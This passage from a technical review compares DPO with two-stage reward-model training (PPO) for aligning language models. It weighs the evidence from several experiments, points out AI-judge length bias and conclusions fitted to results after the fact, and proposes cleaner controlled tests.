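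Shi and colleagues came closest to testing the conditions in their theorems. They trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and treated an existing harmlessness reward model as the ground truth. If that model scores short refusals highly, they are correct by definition, and there is no judge artifact to remove. They ran everything with three seeds.

To limit the language model, they froze the first half of its layers. Two-stage learning then beat online DPO, as their theory predicts. Both methods could learn from the true reward, so neither had better information. To limit the reward model, they trained only its last layers, on a fixed dataset. DPO won, again as predicted, but this test was less even because DPO received exact preference probabilities from the true reward, while two-stage learning relied on the limited reward model. DPO also won when they limited both networks, which they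 attribute to the weak reward model.

However, these experiments didn't use PPO. For stability, Shi and colleagues replaced it with a regression that adjusts the model until the gap in implicit reward between two fresh responses matches the gap in reward. The regression pursues the same KL-penalised objective but has no value model and no clipping. So the results support the theory of two-stage learning but don't show that PPO would behave the same way. Shi and colleagues also say that they didn't tune the settings extensively.

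Gopalan and colleagues compared DPO with their own correction, AuxDPO, and two other DPO variants. AuxDPO gives every response in the data an extra adjustable number, which can absorb the part of the reward that the language model can't represent. After training on UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 27.1% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO, compared with 25.4% before this training. A judge's preferences can't explain the 12-point gap between the two methods, because the test counts correct answers. But the extra numbers might help for other reasons, such as absorbing mislabelled pairs, so the gain doesn't prove that limited capacity was DPO's problem.

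A better test of that explanation is to vary how much of the model can be trained. The researchers trained between a quarter and all of the layers, along with some smaller settings, and repeated each run with 20 seeds. AuxDPO's advantage was substantial when very few parameters could change, which fits the theory. They measured how often the model gave the chosen response a higher log-probability than the rejected one. This avoids the AI judge, but longer responses tend to have lower log-probabilities, so without a length adjustment the measure can favour short responses, the opposite of the judge's bias.

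In Barla and colleagues' tests on AlpacaEval 2, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for the first few passes through the data and then fell sharply, while PEPO's levelled off. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, PEPO reached 76.1%, compared with 70.7% and 69.7% for two earlier methods designed to prevent this decline. The researchers conclude that the theoretical advantage carries over to practice. The results are consistent with that, but the theorem concerns true reward, and the experiment measured win rates decided by an AI judge, which can also rise or fall with changes in style. Comparisons of PPO and DPO that use AI judges have the same problem.

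### Tests that come closer

A more direct test would start from a known reward, such as a formula or a fixed scoring model, and use the Bradley–Terry model to generate preference labels from it. The theorems' assumption about preferences would then hold by design, and the experimenter could score the trained models with the same reward. Giving every response the same number of tokens would remove the need to correct for length. Researchers could change one factor at a time and repeat each setting with several seeds.

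Varying the number of pairs is particularly useful because the unknown constants cancel out. Under Nika and colleagues' rates, ten times as many pairs should divide the error of two-stage learning by about 3.2 and DPO's error by 10, if $\beta$ stays the same for DPO. Researchers would have to measure both errors relative to the best model under the KL penalty, since the error that the penalty itself adds doesn't shrink with more data.

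Those ratios would still not reliably identify each method. The rate for two-stage learning describes the hardest problems, and learning may be faster on easier ones. Barla and colleagues' guarantee for a single DPO-like method contains a $1/\sqrt{n}$ term and a $1/(\beta n)$ term, and the smaller one applies. Part of the difference between the published rates may therefore come from how the researchers proved them.

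The three-response example from Gopalan and colleagues suggests an even simpler experiment, which would keep the true reward, the responses and the total number of pairs fixed and change only how often each comparison appears. If the language model is too limited, DPO's result should shift. Two-stage learning should shift much less, provided that its reward model can represent the true reward and has enough data. Running PPO alongside DPO would test for a difference between the methods that a judge could not have caused.

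### Can theory predict the direction?

Supporters of the theory can reply that it only needs to predict which method wins, not by how much. Shi and colleagues make this kind of argument when they acknowledge that their own models were small and point to larger studies whose results follow the predicted pattern. They interpret the experiments by Ivison and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, where PPO led, as cases with a good reward model, and the experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, where DPO led, as a case with a weak one.

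The studies were sorted into conditions after their results were known. If a PPO win counts as evidence of a good reward model and a DPO win as evidence of a weak one, no result could contradict the theory. In one of the examples, Rafailov and colleagues' film-review experiment, DPO beat PPO even when PPO trained on the true reward, so a weak reward model can't be the whole explanation.

The direction of a measured gap isn't safe from artifacts either. Changing the judge's prompt was enough to reverse PPO's lead on Reddit summaries.

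Predictions about how a gap changes are more robust. Shi and colleagues' theory implies that two-stage learning should improve relative to DPO as preference pairs become scarcer. If a judge's length bias adds two points to PPO's lead at every dataset size, subtracting the gap at one size from the gap at another removes those two points. This works only if the difference in length between PPO and DPO responses stays the same, so researchers would have to report the lengths at each size. The change would also have to be large, because with the paired error of 1.7 points from the earlier example, the difference between two independent gaps has a standard error of 2.4 points.

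Shi and colleagues ran a version of this test without a judge. They trained reward models and DPO models on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs, once with labels for overall quality and once with labels for safety. As the number of pairs fell, the reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward on both kinds of label, which is the direction the theory predicts. The experiment measured how well each method learned the preferences, but it didn't use the reward models to train language models, so it doesn't show whether PPO would turn the advantage into better responses.
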